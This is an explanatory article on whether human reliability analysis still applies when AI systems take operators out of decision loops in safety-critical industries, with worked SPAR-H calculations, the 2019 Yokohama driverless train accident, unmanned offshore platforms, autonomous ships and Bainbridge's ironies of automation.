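# Human-out-of-the-loop AI in safety-critical industries: reliability assessment without an operator, and the obstacles to it

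## The decision loop, major accidents and human reliability analysis

In human-out-of-the-loop AI, an AI system decides and acts without a person taking part in the decision. This is rare in industries where one failure can kill many people, such as nuclear power, chemical processing, offshore oil and gas, shipping, rail and aviation. People in control rooms, on bridges and in cockpits still make most of the safety-critical decisions in these industries, and operating companies and regulators rely on particular human actions to keep a fault from becoming a disaster. Risk analysts use human reliability analysis (HRA) to estimate how often people will fail at those actions.

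If an AI system made every decision, human reliability analysis (HRA) would seem to have nothing left to assess. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) wrote in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* that with the human out of the loop, there will be "no more human actions that require reliability assessments". They added that many obstacles remain before such operation becomes common.

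The claim and its caveat take up three sentences of an eight-page conference paper about AI that assists people. The paper gives no argument for the claim and does not list the obstacles, and it describes the removal of people from the decision loop in these industries as unlikely in the near future. Still, many readers would draw the same inference on their own. The next section tests it. Whether it holds depends on what "the loop" contains and on what HRA analysts count as a human action.

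### Four positions around the loop

In a decision loop, a controller observes the state of a system, decides, acts, and observes again. Skogstad and colleagues describe four positions a human can have relative to this loop, which they took from a 2021 *Harvard Business Review* article by Ross and Taylor on managing AI decision tools.

| Position | What the AI system does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
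| Human in the loop | Informs or proposes | Takes or approves each decision |
| Human in the loop for exceptions | Decides routine cases and passes on unusual ones | Decides the unusual cases |
| Human on the loop | Decides every case | Trains the system or supervises it, depending on the author |
| Human out of the loop | Decides and acts | Has no part in the decision |

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes a strict version of the first position, in which the system takes no action without a human's approval. This suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, but suits a fast-moving process much less well.

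The consultancy Blue Polaris continued the *Harvard Business Review* article as a series on its blog. Its post *Human in the loop for exceptions* describes having a person handle exceptions as probably the most common choice among the company's clients, who want a high rate of automated decisions with some room for human intervention. The company dislikes one variant, in which the computer recommends a decision and a person may override it, because that person may have to accept or reject the recommendation very quickly, with no chance to investigate how the computer reached it.

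People still have a role even in the last row of the table. Blue Polaris gives two kinds of example for *Human out of the loop*: systems that will be out of touch for a long time, such as the Mayflower Autonomous Ship, and systems with too many players and parameters for a person to follow, such as automated bidding. In both, people set objectives that they can understand and change, but they cannot foresee how changing them will affect the system's decisions. Blue Polaris adds that such systems are uncommon in large, regulated companies.

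The term "on the loop" causes the most confusion. Skogstad and colleagues use it for a trainer, someone who stands outside the individual decisions and gives the system feedback so that it improves over time. Blue Polaris' *Managing AI Decision-Making Part 3* describes a similar role at a life and health insurer, where a mobile application chose sales offers in real time while the agent talked to the customer. No one reviewed individual offers, and a poor one loses a sale. The marketing staff studied data on the system's choices and then changed its behaviour.

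Most other authors use "human on the loop" to mean a supervisor. In the aerospace paper, this person receives status updates and gives guidance while the system acts independently. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) treats being in the loop and being on it as forms of real-time oversight, in which people monitor, control and intervene when needed. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the term another meaning. Its expert on the loop reviews the system's output and may modify it, typically when the system reports low confidence, while its expert *in* the loop does the task in the system's place. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) uses "human in the loop" for what Ross and Taylor call "for exceptions".

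Some of this confusion is historical. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), several traditions came to use the same phrase, "human in the loop", for different roles. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human is a person who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, a person whose responses are used for further training. The trainer on the loop seems to come from the machine-learning tradition, and the supervisor from the other two.

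In 2024, Skogstad and colleagues expected no on-the-loop systems where a major accident is possible, because training by feedback is a form of trial and error and the errors must have minor consequences. This argument is sound for trainers but doesn't apply to supervisors, and they wrote that supervisory roles fit well within many current uses of HRA. They also remarked, in a parenthesis, that an analysis of the trainer's reliability "could in itself be interesting", thereby conceding that a person can be outside every individual decision and still do something worth assessing.

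### Automation, AI and remote control

Machines replaced people in some safety decisions long before anyone called the machines intelligent. An automatic reactor trip inserts the control rods when a measured value crosses a limit, without waiting for the crew. In a publication of the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, one speaker treated automation as anything that partly or fully performs a function that a human operator did perform or conceivably could. On this view, an autonomous system is just a highly automated one. His example was an Austrian attack on Venice in 1849 with unmanned balloons carrying explosives.

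Skogstad and colleagues use the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition of AI, which is almost as broad. It covers technology that, for objectives set by people, generates content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its environment. This includes both machine learning and systems that apply programmed logic to stored knowledge, so whether a system makes decisions does not distinguish AI from ordinary automation.

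For a risk analyst, the useful distinction is between a rule that an engineer wrote and a behaviour that a system learned from data. Another engineer can read the trip rule, compare it with the physics of the reactor and test the relay, but nobody wrote down the rule that a deep neural network follows. Skogstad and colleagues argue that the network's millions or billions of parameters make it hard, perhaps impossible, to understand its decisions or predict its behaviour reliably. They add that any analysis of a system that keeps learning in service soon goes out of date. Freezing the model after training stops it from changing but doesn't make it easier to understand.

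Remote operation still keeps a person in the loop. A ship with nobody aboard may have a captain ashore who steers it over a data link, and an offshore platform without a crew may have a control room on land. The National Academies publication distinguishes direct control, in which an operator handles the vehicle, from management by consent, in which the system decides and then notifies the operator for approval. Both arrangements are the same whether the operator is on site or remote. Remote control does change the operator's working conditions, and it adds the data link to the things that can fail. An HRA analyst would have as much to do as with an operator on site.

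### Major accidents and the human share in them

A major accident is an acute event, such as a large fire, explosion or toxic release, that can cause several deaths or serious environmental harm. The category is narrower than "safety-critical". *The Role of AI in Detecting and Mitigating Human Errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) describes safety-critical industries as those that depend heavily on people and in which failure can threaten human safety, property or the environment. Its list includes healthcare, where a single mistake usually harms one patient, whereas a mistake on an oil platform can kill the whole crew. Companies and regulators demand a formal risk calculation because a single accident can kill so many people.

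Much of the appeal of removing the operator comes from statistics on human error. Gursel and colleagues collected estimates that human error causes 75 per cent of aviation accidents, 75 to 96 per cent of maritime casualties, 80 per cent of accidents in process industries and 70 per cent in oil and gas. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 50 to 90 per cent across industries.

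Gursel and colleagues note that these percentages vary with the definition of error and the way of counting, and Xiao and colleagues warn that the label "human error" tends to hide the deeper causes of failure in a system. The percentages also leave out the faults that operators handle correctly. If operators at a plant catch ninety-nine dangerous faults and mishandle the hundredth, the accident record will contain only that one event, with human error as a cause. A share of accidents therefore cannot show whether the plant would be safer without its operators. That requires the probability that people fail when they need to act, which HRA supplies.

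### How a human reliability analysis works

Alan Swain, the American engineering psychologist who shaped the field, deliberately defined HRA loosely, as any method for estimating human reliability. In practice, HRA usually supports a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines equipment and human failures into accident sequences and estimates the frequency of each. Companies and regulators also use HRA to analyze past events, but this section is about its use for prediction.

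The analyst first identifies a human failure event, which is a specific failure with a consequence for the plant, usually with a time limit, such as "the crew does not start emergency cooling within forty minutes". The analyst uses operator interviews, written procedures and simulator sessions to find out which actions the plant depends on and what could go wrong with them. An action that the safety analysis relies on to prevent or limit an accident is called a credited human action.

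The analyst next assigns a base probability for that type of task and adjusts it for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress, poor displays or inadequate training. Methods differ in how they sort tasks. SPAR-H, a 2005 method that Gertman and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory wrote for the US nuclear regulator, separates diagnosis from action. HEART uses a list of generic task types, and CREAM uses "control modes". The adjusted figure is the human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that a person fails at the action when it is needed. The analyst then enters the HEP into the accident sequence alongside the failure probabilities of pumps and valves.

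This procedure descends from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain worked on it from the early 1960s and published the full handbook, written for nuclear plant control rooms, with Guttmann in 1983. A THERP analyst breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, finds an error probability for each in the handbook's tables, and combines the steps in a branching tree. Skogstad and colleagues call THERP arguably the first HRA method and note that analysts still cite and use its numbers, including in other industries and with technology that control rooms did not have in 1983.

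Swain also distinguished errors of omission, failing to do something required, from errors of commission, doing something wrong or unnecessary. Omissions are easier to model because each required action has only one, whereas a crew could do any number of wrong things, and an analyst has to think of each one before assigning it a probability.

THERP made two further ideas standard. One is recovery, the idea that an error does no harm if somebody notices and corrects it in time. If a technician leaves a valve closed once in a hundred times, and a colleague who checks the work misses one such error in ten, the valve stays closed once in a thousand times.

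The other idea, dependence, means that the two error probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. The colleague may trust the technician, use the same faulty drawing or share the same mistaken belief about the plant. Once the first person has failed, the second is therefore more likely to fail too. Swain and Guttmann set up five levels, from zero to complete dependence, with a formula for each. If *P* is the second person's error probability taken alone, low dependence raises it to (1 + 19*P*)/20, moderate dependence to (1 + 6*P*)/7 and high dependence to (1 + *P*)/2. Under complete dependence the second failure is certain. For the colleague who misses one error in ten, moderate dependence more than doubles the probability of a miss, from 0.1 to about 0.23.

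HRA analysts also sort human actions by when they occur, into the Types A, B and C that Xiao and colleagues list. Type A actions, mostly maintenance, testing and calibration, come before the accident sequence begins. An error in one can go unnoticed for months, until the plant needs the equipment. Type B actions start the sequence. Type C actions respond to it, and analysts divide them further, for instance into steps that a procedure requires and repairs that the crew improvises.

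Human actions contributed to the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania before it began, at its start and during the response. Someone had earlier left closed the valves that connect the backup feedwater pumps to the steam generators. The accident started when the main feedwater pumps stopped while workers were trying to clear a blockage in the plant's water-purification equipment. The operators then misread the state of the reactor, partly because an indicator light misled them about a stuck valve, and cut back the emergency cooling water. Cutting it back was an error of commission that did much to cause the partial meltdown. The maintenance staff took no part in the control-room decisions, but their actions also belong in a risk assessment.

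### A worked example

SPAR-H is the simplest example of the arithmetic, and Boring and Blackman describe it as widely used among industry and regulators. It has eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the human-machine interface, fitness for duty and work processes. Each factor has a few levels, typically for nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and each level has a multiplier. Some factors also have levels for better than nominal performance. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its analysts five steps: classify the event as diagnosis, action or both; rate the factors; calculate the probability; account for dependence; and apply a minimum value, so that favourable ratings cannot drive the result towards zero.

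Suppose a reactor has lost its normal feedwater and the automatic backup has failed. The crew must work out what has happened and start another source of cooling. Stress is high, the diagnosis is moderately complex, and every other factor is nominal. In SPAR-H, the base error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, and the multipliers are 2 for high stress and 2 for moderate complexity.

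- Diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 (high stress) × 2 (moderate complexity) = 0.04
- Action: 0.001 × 2 (high stress) = 0.002
- Total: 0.04 + 0.002 = 0.042

On this estimate, the crew would fail in about one of every twenty-four such emergencies. Diagnosis errors account for 95 per cent of the probability of failure, so an aid that halved them would reduce that probability to 0.022. A device that started the cooling flawlessly on the crew's command would reduce it only to 0.04.

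The analyst then uses the HEP of 0.042 to calculate the frequency of the whole sequence. Suppose, with invented figures for the equipment, that feedwater fails once in ten years and the automatic backup fails once in a hundred demands. The sequence frequency is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.042, or 0.000042 per year, about once in 24,000 years. If the analyst also credits a second crew action with the same HEP and treats it as independent, the probability that both actions fail is 0.042 × 0.042, or about 0.0018. With moderate dependence it is about 0.0075, more than four times as high. This increase comes entirely from the analyst's judgement of how much one mistake raises the chance of the next, since the equipment is the same in both cases.

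The ratings affect the result just as much. If a colleague judged the stress extreme and the task highly complex, SPAR-H would apply a multiplier of 5 for each. The diagnosis figure would become 0.25, and adding an action figure of 0.005 would give a total of 0.255, six times the first analyst's result for the same emergency.

SPAR-H has no multiplier meant for an AI assistant. Skogstad and colleagues considered treating the assistant as a source of complexity, as a question of whether operators have enough training to work with it, or as part of the human-machine interface, a factor that already covers the adequacy of software. Petro-HRA, a method for the petroleum industry, has a teamwork factor that could cover an AI system if analysts came to see it as more like a colleague than a program, which Skogstad and colleagues called science fiction for now. An analyst could apply any of these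 factors, but their multipliers were chosen for other technology. Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and new factors, if static methods remain in use at all. Static methods, such as SPAR-H, assign a fixed probability to a fixed event. As an alternative, they point to dynamic HRA, which simulates the crew and the plant as the accident unfolds.

### How uncertain the numbers are

The figure 0.042 is less precise than it looks. SPAR-H places a wide probability distribution around a mean of 0.042, with the central 90 per cent running from below 0.001 to above 0.1. The base values in THERP and its successors rely a good deal on expert judgement, because serious emergencies are too rare for failure rates to be estimated by counting. Ekanem (2013), in *A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)*, listed weaknesses that remained after decades of work: no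 explicit causal model grounded in psychology, no explicit way to model how human failures depend on one another, and too little consistency, traceability and reproducibility. She said such problems had contributed to the variability in results.

Two large studies tested the methods against real crews. In the International HRA Empirical Study, licensed operators at the Halden research simulator in Norway worked through easier and harder versions of two simulated emergencies, a ruptured steam generator tube and a total loss of feedwater. Teams of analysts, most using different methods, received the same description of the plant and the scenarios. They predicted how likely the crews were to fail and what would go wrong, without seeing how the crews had performed. Independent assessors then compared these predictions with the crews' behaviour. The analysts had some success in telling hard actions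 from easy ones, but their estimates for a single action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and no method was consistently the best. Analysts using methods that required little qualitative analysis tended to miss why crews got into trouble.

That design could not show whether disagreements came from the methods or from the teams using them. The US HRA Empirical Study, with crews at an American plant's training simulator, therefore had more than one team apply the same method. Results still differed substantially between teams using the same method. Part of this spread comes from differences in how deeply analysts examine the scenario and how they turn their findings into ratings.

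Neither study could show whether the probabilities are right in absolute terms. Fourteen crews faced the tube rupture at Halden. If the true probability of failure on some action were 0.042, there would be a 55 per cent chance that none of the fourteen would fail, and if it were ten times smaller, the chance would be 94 per cent. Seeing no failures is therefore weak evidence for the lower probability over the higher one, and it is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with a failure probability as high as 0.19. Crews in a simulator also know that something is about to go wrong, unlike crews on a quiet night shift.

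HuREX, a later framework that Gursel and colleagues describe, collects data from nuclear simulators and real events and uses statistical regression to estimate error probabilities. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the NRC, replaces the division into diagnosis and action with five mental and social functions (detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams) and links each to specific ways it can fail. More data and better psychology should reduce the differences between analysts' estimates, but observed failures will remain scarce for the rarest emergencies.

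HEPs are still useful for identifying which human actions dominate a plant's risk, because that ranking can hold even when the individual values are quite inaccurate. They are much weaker as a benchmark. Proving that an AI controller is more reliable than the crew it replaces requires a figure for the crew, and for many emergency actions competent analysts' estimates would differ by up to a factor of ten.

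## Whether removing the operator leaves any human action to assess

The conclusion that Skogstad and colleagues reached follows from three premises:

1. HRA assesses human actions whose failure contributes to accidents.
2. Out-of-the-loop operation removes people from decisions.
3. No human action outside the decision loop contributes to accidents in a way that HRA must count.

Premise 1 roughly restates the purpose of HRA, and premise 2 restates the definition of out-of-the-loop operation. Together they show only that one group of human actions disappears, the decisions made in the loop. The rest of the conclusion depends on premise 3, which makes two claims. The first is causal, that people outside the loop do not contribute to accidents. The second is about method, that if they do contribute, someone other than the HRA analyst should deal with it.

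Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *InSight-R*, reject the causal assertion. They argue that an "unmanned" nuclear plant would still be subject to human error, because people would design, configure and maintain it and intervene remotely. They make this point in the introduction to a paper about operators' errors at digital control-room displays, and they offer no data for it. Their list also includes both maintenance, which HRA analysts have assessed for decades, and design, which they mostly leave to others. Premise 3 could therefore fail for some of these actions and hold for others.

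### The human actions that remain

| Human action | How a failure could contribute to an accident | Can existing HRA give it a probability? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance and calibration | A badly calibrated sensor feeds the AI system a false value | Yes |
| Restoring equipment after a test | A valve stays closed and blocks the emergency water | Yes |
| Entering limits | The AI system works to a wrong limit | For a typing slip, but not for a poor choice of limit |
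| Selecting training data | The data omit a rare condition that later occurs | No |
| Approving updates | A faulty version goes into service | In part |
| Remote intervention | The operator responds late or wrongly | Yes, with figures borrowed from other settings |
| Emergency response | Help arrives too late to limit the harm | For single actions, but hardly for the whole response |

HRA is best equipped to assess maintenance, calibration and the restoration of equipment after tests. ASEP, a shortened version of THERP that Swain published in 1987, starts from an error probability of 0.03 for each critical step in these tasks. An independent check by a second person reduces it to 0.003.

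Even at 0.003, such errors can matter as much as the operator's. In the earlier example, the reactor loses its normal feedwater once in ten years. If a flawless AI controller replaces the crew, the accident sequence that ended in crew error, with a frequency of 0.000042 per year, disappears. But the automatic backup and the alternative cooling source might each have a valve that technicians close for testing and then leave closed with a probability of 0.003. If the same technicians restore both valves, with moderate dependence between the two errors, the probability that both are left closed is 0.003 × 0.145, or about 0.00044. The plant then loses all its cooling water by this route 0.000044 times per year, slightly more often than it did through crew error.

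This route to an accident existed before the AI controller, but the crew had a chance of finding the closed valves. At Three Mile Island, an operator noticed the closed valves about eight minutes into the accident and opened them. An AI controller could do the same only if the valves had motors and working position sensors.

Entering limits is partly clerical, and THERP has tables for misreading and miscopying numbers. An engineer who chooses too high a limit and enters it correctly has made a different kind of mistake. No procedure contains the right value, so an analyst can't define the error as a departure from procedure.

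Selecting training data is even harder to assess. An engineer who assembles millions of plant records has no clear criterion for failure, because the importance of a gap in the data depends on how the trained model behaves under the missing condition. An analyst could break the work into smaller steps, such as checking that the data cover every fault on the plant's hazard list. Those steps would fit THERP's format, but its data come from control-room work and would not apply to them.

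Approving an update is a check on someone else's work, so THERP's dependence formulas apply. If the approver relies on the developer's own test results, high dependence is a reasonable rating, which implies that the approver misses at least half of the faulty updates. HRA has no figure for how often developers submit faulty updates, which is a question for software testing.

A defender of the claim could object to the entry on remote intervention, because a system that needs a person to take over difficult cases still has a human in the loop. The objection is fair, but it limits the claim to far fewer systems than people call autonomous. Some physical work also remains under the strictest definition. For example, an AI system may decide that a manual valve must be open and send a technician to open it. An analyst using SPAR-H would still have to assess the technician's action, though there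 would be no human diagnosis to assess.

### The driverless train that ran backwards

On the evening of 1 June 2019, a driverless train on Yokohama's Seaside Line left the Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffer at the end of the track. Three days later, The Japan Times (2019) reported that 14 passengers had been injured. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) gives the final count as 17 of the 25 people aboard, 12 of them seriously injured.

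This case is a useful test of premise 3 because the line had run without crews since 1994. Dispatchers watched the trains from a control office and could stop them, but no person took part in the decision to depart. However, nobody died, so this was not a major accident, and the train ran on fixed logic that engineers had designed, without machine learning.

Two command cables set the direction of the motors, one live for outbound running and the other for inbound. If neither was live, the motor controllers kept the last direction they had received. The outbound cable broke during an outbound trip earlier that evening, but the train carried on normally because the controllers kept the outbound setting. The return trip used the intact inbound cable. When the train was due to leave Shin-Sugita outbound again at 20:15, neither cable was live, so the controllers kept the inbound setting and the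 train accelerated towards the end of the track.

The ground control equipment had received confirmation that the train was set to run outbound, but that confirmation came from a different pair of cables, which selected the front cab. The train's function for detecting backward movement didn't help either, since it worked only when one of the direction cables was live. The train hit the buffer, which was designed for 10 km/h, at 25 km/h.

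A remote operator could hardly have prevented this, because the dispatchers had no alarm before departure and only eight seconds passed between the first movement and the impact. The Japan Transport Safety Board notes that a crew on board would be expected to notice the wrong direction and stop the train. On a train without a crew, the designers have to provide automatic detection instead.

People contributed to the accident years earlier, when workers building the car in 2013 laid a bundle of cables against the sharp edge of a steel rail that the bundle hid from view. Vibration wore through the insulation over some 522,000 kilometres. No one inspected the wiring in that compartment after the workers had finished. The manufacturer relied on an electrical test, which a cable touching steel will pass as long as its insulation lasts. Eleven days before the accident, a monthly inspection recorded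 the train's wiring as "good". The Board thought routine inspection could hardly have found the damage, because checking individual wires means undoing many fastenings, which may itself cause faults.

The designers had also removed a safeguard. In the original design, the direction cables themselves supplied the confirmation to the ground. The operating company and the manufacturer changed this during the design review because the train sometimes had to creep backwards to correct its stopping position, which the system would have registered as a mismatch. In 32 review meetings, the two companies considered broken cables in part of the control circuit but not in the part that set the direction. The manufacturer believed that the motor controllers used the stored direction only for braking, while the firm that made the controllers assumed that other circuits would withhold power if the direction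 command was missing. The Board looked at six other Japanese operators of driverless lines, and all of them compared several direction signals and kept the train still if the signals disagreed.

The accident refutes the causal part of premise 3, since people who had no part in the train's decisions helped cause the accident. The part about method is more defensible. An HRA analyst could have assigned a probability to the wiring error and the missing inspection, because both concern a definite task with a definite way to fail. But engineers could have found the design mistake by asking what the train would do if that cable broke, without estimating how reliable the designers were. The Board recommended this kind of systematic hazard analysis.

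People also dealt with the consequences. Station staff boarded the train within about three minutes and led passengers out through the one platform gate that lined up with a door. When service resumed three days after the accident, the company put drivers back in control until it knew the cause. Human action therefore became a safety barrier again once the company lost confidence in the automation.

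### Platforms that people only visit

Many offshore platforms have no permanent crew. Ramboll's *Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* (2016), a study for the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, counted 148 among the 590 platforms in the UK sector, 5 of 99 in Norway and more than 1,000 in the US part of the Gulf of Mexico. The most complex have process equipment and a fire-water system and run for one to five weeks between visits. Some of the simplest run for six months to two years between visits. Operators on another platform or ashore monitor and control them, so humans are not strictly out of the loop. The platforms still show what happens to human work when nobody stays on site.

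Part of that work moves to the remote control room. Remote operators can shut down most of the larger types of platform, but if a shutdown starts on the platform itself, somebody may have to travel there to reset it. On some simpler platforms, an operator can reset the equipment remotely while watching it on camera. Restarting production while gas is still leaking would be an ordinary human failure event, since it involves a procedure and a display that a person can misread.

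The rest of the work moves to maintenance visits. *HSE Engineering of Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* (Pat-El, Mol and Drenth, 2016) describes platforms that people visit only for routine inspection and planned maintenance, often crossing from a ship on a movable gangway. A visitor may fall or get caught between the gangway and the platform, and a ship that loses its position may hit process equipment.

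Escape also becomes more complicated. The ship usually waits up to 500 metres away. One gangway supplier estimated that it takes one to two minutes to get the gangway ready after an alarm, not counting the time the ship needs to return. If the ship stays close, this falls to 20 to 30 seconds, but the ship is then more likely to hit the platform and more exposed to a fire on it. Pat-El and colleagues add that data on failure rates for these gangways are scarce, which makes the risk hard to calculate.

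Helicopter visits carry risks of their own, and a series of crashes helped to make the gangway ships attractive, according to Offshore Engineer (2020).

Ten people living on a hypothetical platform would spend 87,600 person-hours there in a year. Six people visiting for eight hours every three weeks would spend about 816, less than 1 per cent as many. Even if an hour of maintenance were ten times as dangerous as an average hour of residence, the total risk on board would fall by about 90 per cent. That figure excludes the risk from the visitors' 200 or so crossings a year. The human errors that can still happen on the platform are concentrated in maintenance.

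Unattended operation therefore seems to benefit the workforce, but it doesn't reduce what the operating company has to demonstrate. UK offshore safety law sets the same requirements for normally unmanned and manned installations, according to the trade publication Upstream.

### Ships with an operator ashore

Researchers have also extended HRA to autonomous ships, where the remaining operator sits in a shore control centre. In *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center*, Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2018) point out that moving the operator ashore introduces new factors in human error. In *Risk assessment in the design phase of maritime autonomous ships*, Hoem (2022) still regards human action as the final and most important barrier against accidents.

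According to *Design for resilient human-system interaction in autonomy*, the shore centre is mainly a back-up in current designs. If the AI system cannot solve a navigation problem, the ship goes into a fail-safe state. An operator ashore then solves the problem and returns the ship to autonomous operation.

A conventional HRA would examine the operator's tasks and treat the ship's AI system as one of the operator's working conditions. *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (Ramos, Thieme, Utne and Mosleh, 2019) presents a method that analyses the operator and the AI system together. The analyst first draws an event sequence diagram, which outlines how a scenario such as a collision could develop and includes events from both the ship and the operator. In the concurrent task analysis that follows, the analyst uses fixed rules to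 break down each side's tasks in parallel and marks where one side's task depends on the other's. The result shows how a failure on one side spreads to the other.

Applied in simplified form to the handover from ship to shore, the analysis might look like this:

| Stage | Ship's AI system | Shore operator | Effect of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Detects a vessel on a crossing course and finds no safe manoeuvre | Monitors the ship | Without an alarm, the operator has no reason to look closely |
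| Alert | Enters the fail-safe state and sends an alarm with sensor data | Notices the alarm and studies the data | With missing data, a careful operator can still misjudge the situation |
| Decision | Holds the fail-safe state | Chooses a manoeuvre | A late choice leaves less room to turn |
| Manoeuvre | Carries out the command | Sends the command over the data link | If the link fails, a correct decision has no effect |
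| Return | Resumes autonomous navigation | Confirms that the danger is over | Handing back too early recreates the problem |

SPAR-H can give a rough probability that the operator fails. If stress is high and everything else is nominal, the probability is 0.01 × 2 for diagnosis plus 0.001 × 2 for action, or 0.022. If the AI system also raises the alarm so late that the operator has barely enough time for the diagnosis, the diagnosis term is multiplied by 10 and the total rises to 0.202.

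The operator is just as skilled in the second case, and most of the increase comes from the ship's late detection. A conventional analysis would record this as a human error made under time pressure, but the concurrent analysis traces it to the AI system's task, where a designer can address it. The figures come from nuclear control rooms.

This work doesn't show that HRA would still apply if the operator were removed completely. *Human-System Concurrent Task Analysis* (2020), which applies the same approach to remotely operated vehicles, justifies the method partly on the ground that most systems are not expected to become fully autonomous in the near or intermediate future. For a ship that never requested human help, the operator's column would be empty, leaving only an analysis of the machine.

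### What is left of the claim on a narrower reading

Skogstad and colleagues have a good reply to most of these cases. Their paper is about predictive analyses of human reliability "in accident scenarios", so they may have meant only the decisions that operators make once something has gone wrong. On this view, design errors such as the one at Yokohama were never a matter for HRA, and engineers have always handled them through quality assurance, hazard analysis and testing.

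The claim is correct in this sense. Out-of-the-loop operation would remove the crew's diagnosis errors, which dominated the feedwater example. Analysts would also no longer have to make the awkward judgement of how much crew errors depend on each other.

If operators make no decisions after a fault, no such decisions need assessing. This narrow claim is close to true by definition, but it does not support the broader claim that no human actions would require assessment. Maintenance errors before an accident have been part of HRA since THERP, and removing the operator gives no reason to drop them. US rules for nuclear plants also require an analysis of human errors even where the safety analysis credits no operator action.

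The appeal to quality assurance is weaker for AI than it was for the train. A reviewer could have traced the train's circuit on paper and found the fault. The people who choose an AI system's training data do part of the work that circuit designers used to do, but a reviewer cannot trace the learned rule in the same way. Testing the trained system may fill this gap, but it would assess the system's reliability rather than the engineer's.

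### A plant that nobody touches

The claim that no human action remains to assess comes closest to being true for an imaginary plant that workers seal after commissioning. An AI system runs it for twenty years, and nobody maintains it, updates it or changes its limits. No operator can make a mistake there, and no technician can leave a valve closed after a test.

People could still have made mistakes before the plant was sealed. The damaged cable in Yokohama had probably touched the rail since the car was built, and a sealed plant could contain the same fault. An HRA analyst could estimate how likely such errors were during construction and commissioning, but would have to leave out the later tests and inspections that normally give people a chance to correct them. A valve left closed on the last day before sealing would stay closed for twenty years, unless the AI system could detect the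 error and open the valve.

Sealing the plant would also leave hidden faults unrepaired. Suppose a standby pump develops hidden faults at a rate of one per million hours. If technicians test it every month and repair any fault they find, the average chance that a hidden fault has disabled it is about 0.0004. If there is also a 0.003 chance that they leave its valve closed after a test, the total is 0.0034. In the sealed plant nobody tests the pump, and the average chance that a hidden fault has disabled it is about 0.08 over twenty years, more than twenty times the total for the tested pump.

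With these figures, human maintenance prevents far more failures than it causes. To do without it, the designers would need either a far more reliable pump or machines that could test and repair the pump. Until they have one or the other, technicians will keep coming to the plant, and HRA analysts will still have to assess their errors.

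## Operators who are in the loop only on paper

The sealed plant's designers chose to do without an operator, but an operator can also drop out of the decision loop without anybody choosing it. The operator still sits in the control room, the procedures still require intervention if the AI system goes wrong, and the risk assessment still credits that intervention. But after years in which the system has hardly ever gone wrong, the operator no longer follows what the process is doing. Skogstad and colleagues call this an unintended out-of-the-loop situation and describe a gradual drift in which operators trust the system more, react more slowly and become less likely to take control.

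For a risk analyst, an operator's drift out of the loop is worse than deliberate removal. Designers who remove the operator know that nobody will catch a fault, so they can add automatic detection. When the operator drifts out, people still rely on them to catch faults. No engineer approves the change, and the human error probability (HEP) in the risk model keeps the value that an analyst chose when the operator had regular practice.

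### How the drift happens

Suppose an AI system takes over the cooling of a chemical reactor, and an operator must step in if it makes a dangerous mistake. In the first months, the operator compares its decisions with what he would have done. The system is nearly always right, so he finds few errors and checks less often. Because he no longer controls the cooling by hand, his skill and his feel for the reactor also fade. When the system does make a dangerous mistake, he notices it late, takes longer to work out what is wrong, and acts too late to help.

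The system's reliability drives this process. Weekly failures would keep the operator suspicious and well practised, but a system that fails once in ten years gives him almost no experience of failure. Skogstad and colleagues adapt the old saying about 99 per cent boredom and 1 per cent terror to "99.9999% boredom and 0.0001% not realizing you should have taken control".

### Bainbridge's argument

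Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described most of this mechanism in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), when computers were spreading through process plants. She pointed out that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those usually include the hardest one, taking over when the automation fails. Her evidence is stronger for some parts of the argument than for others.

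The evidence is strongest on attention. Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, showed that after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens, even highly motivated people no longer notice changes reliably. Automatic alarms are a partial remedy. They work well when a temperature crosses a limit, but less well when an AI makes a wrong decision while every measured value still looks normal. Bainbridge also noted that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled, and she asked who would notice if the alarm system itself stopped working.

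Operators can miss a failure even when they are busy. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) describes the crash of a Boeing 737-800 near Amsterdam in February 2009, which killed nine people. The radar altimeter on the captain's side, which measures height above the ground, had failed. The crew knew this but did not realise that the automatic throttle was using the false reading. The throttle cut the thrust too far and the aircraft stalled. The cockpit display showed the same message for this behaviour as for another that the crew would have expected. The pilots were in the middle of a landing approach, and they missed the problem because the automation's behaviour was hard to recognise as a failure, not because they were bored.

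Bainbridge had less evidence on trust. She wrote that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, but she cited no measurements of this. She also quoted an observation from a 1972 article by Sinaiko that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light, but often overrode it when loads were heavy. Reliance may therefore depend on how busy the operator is as well as on the system's record.

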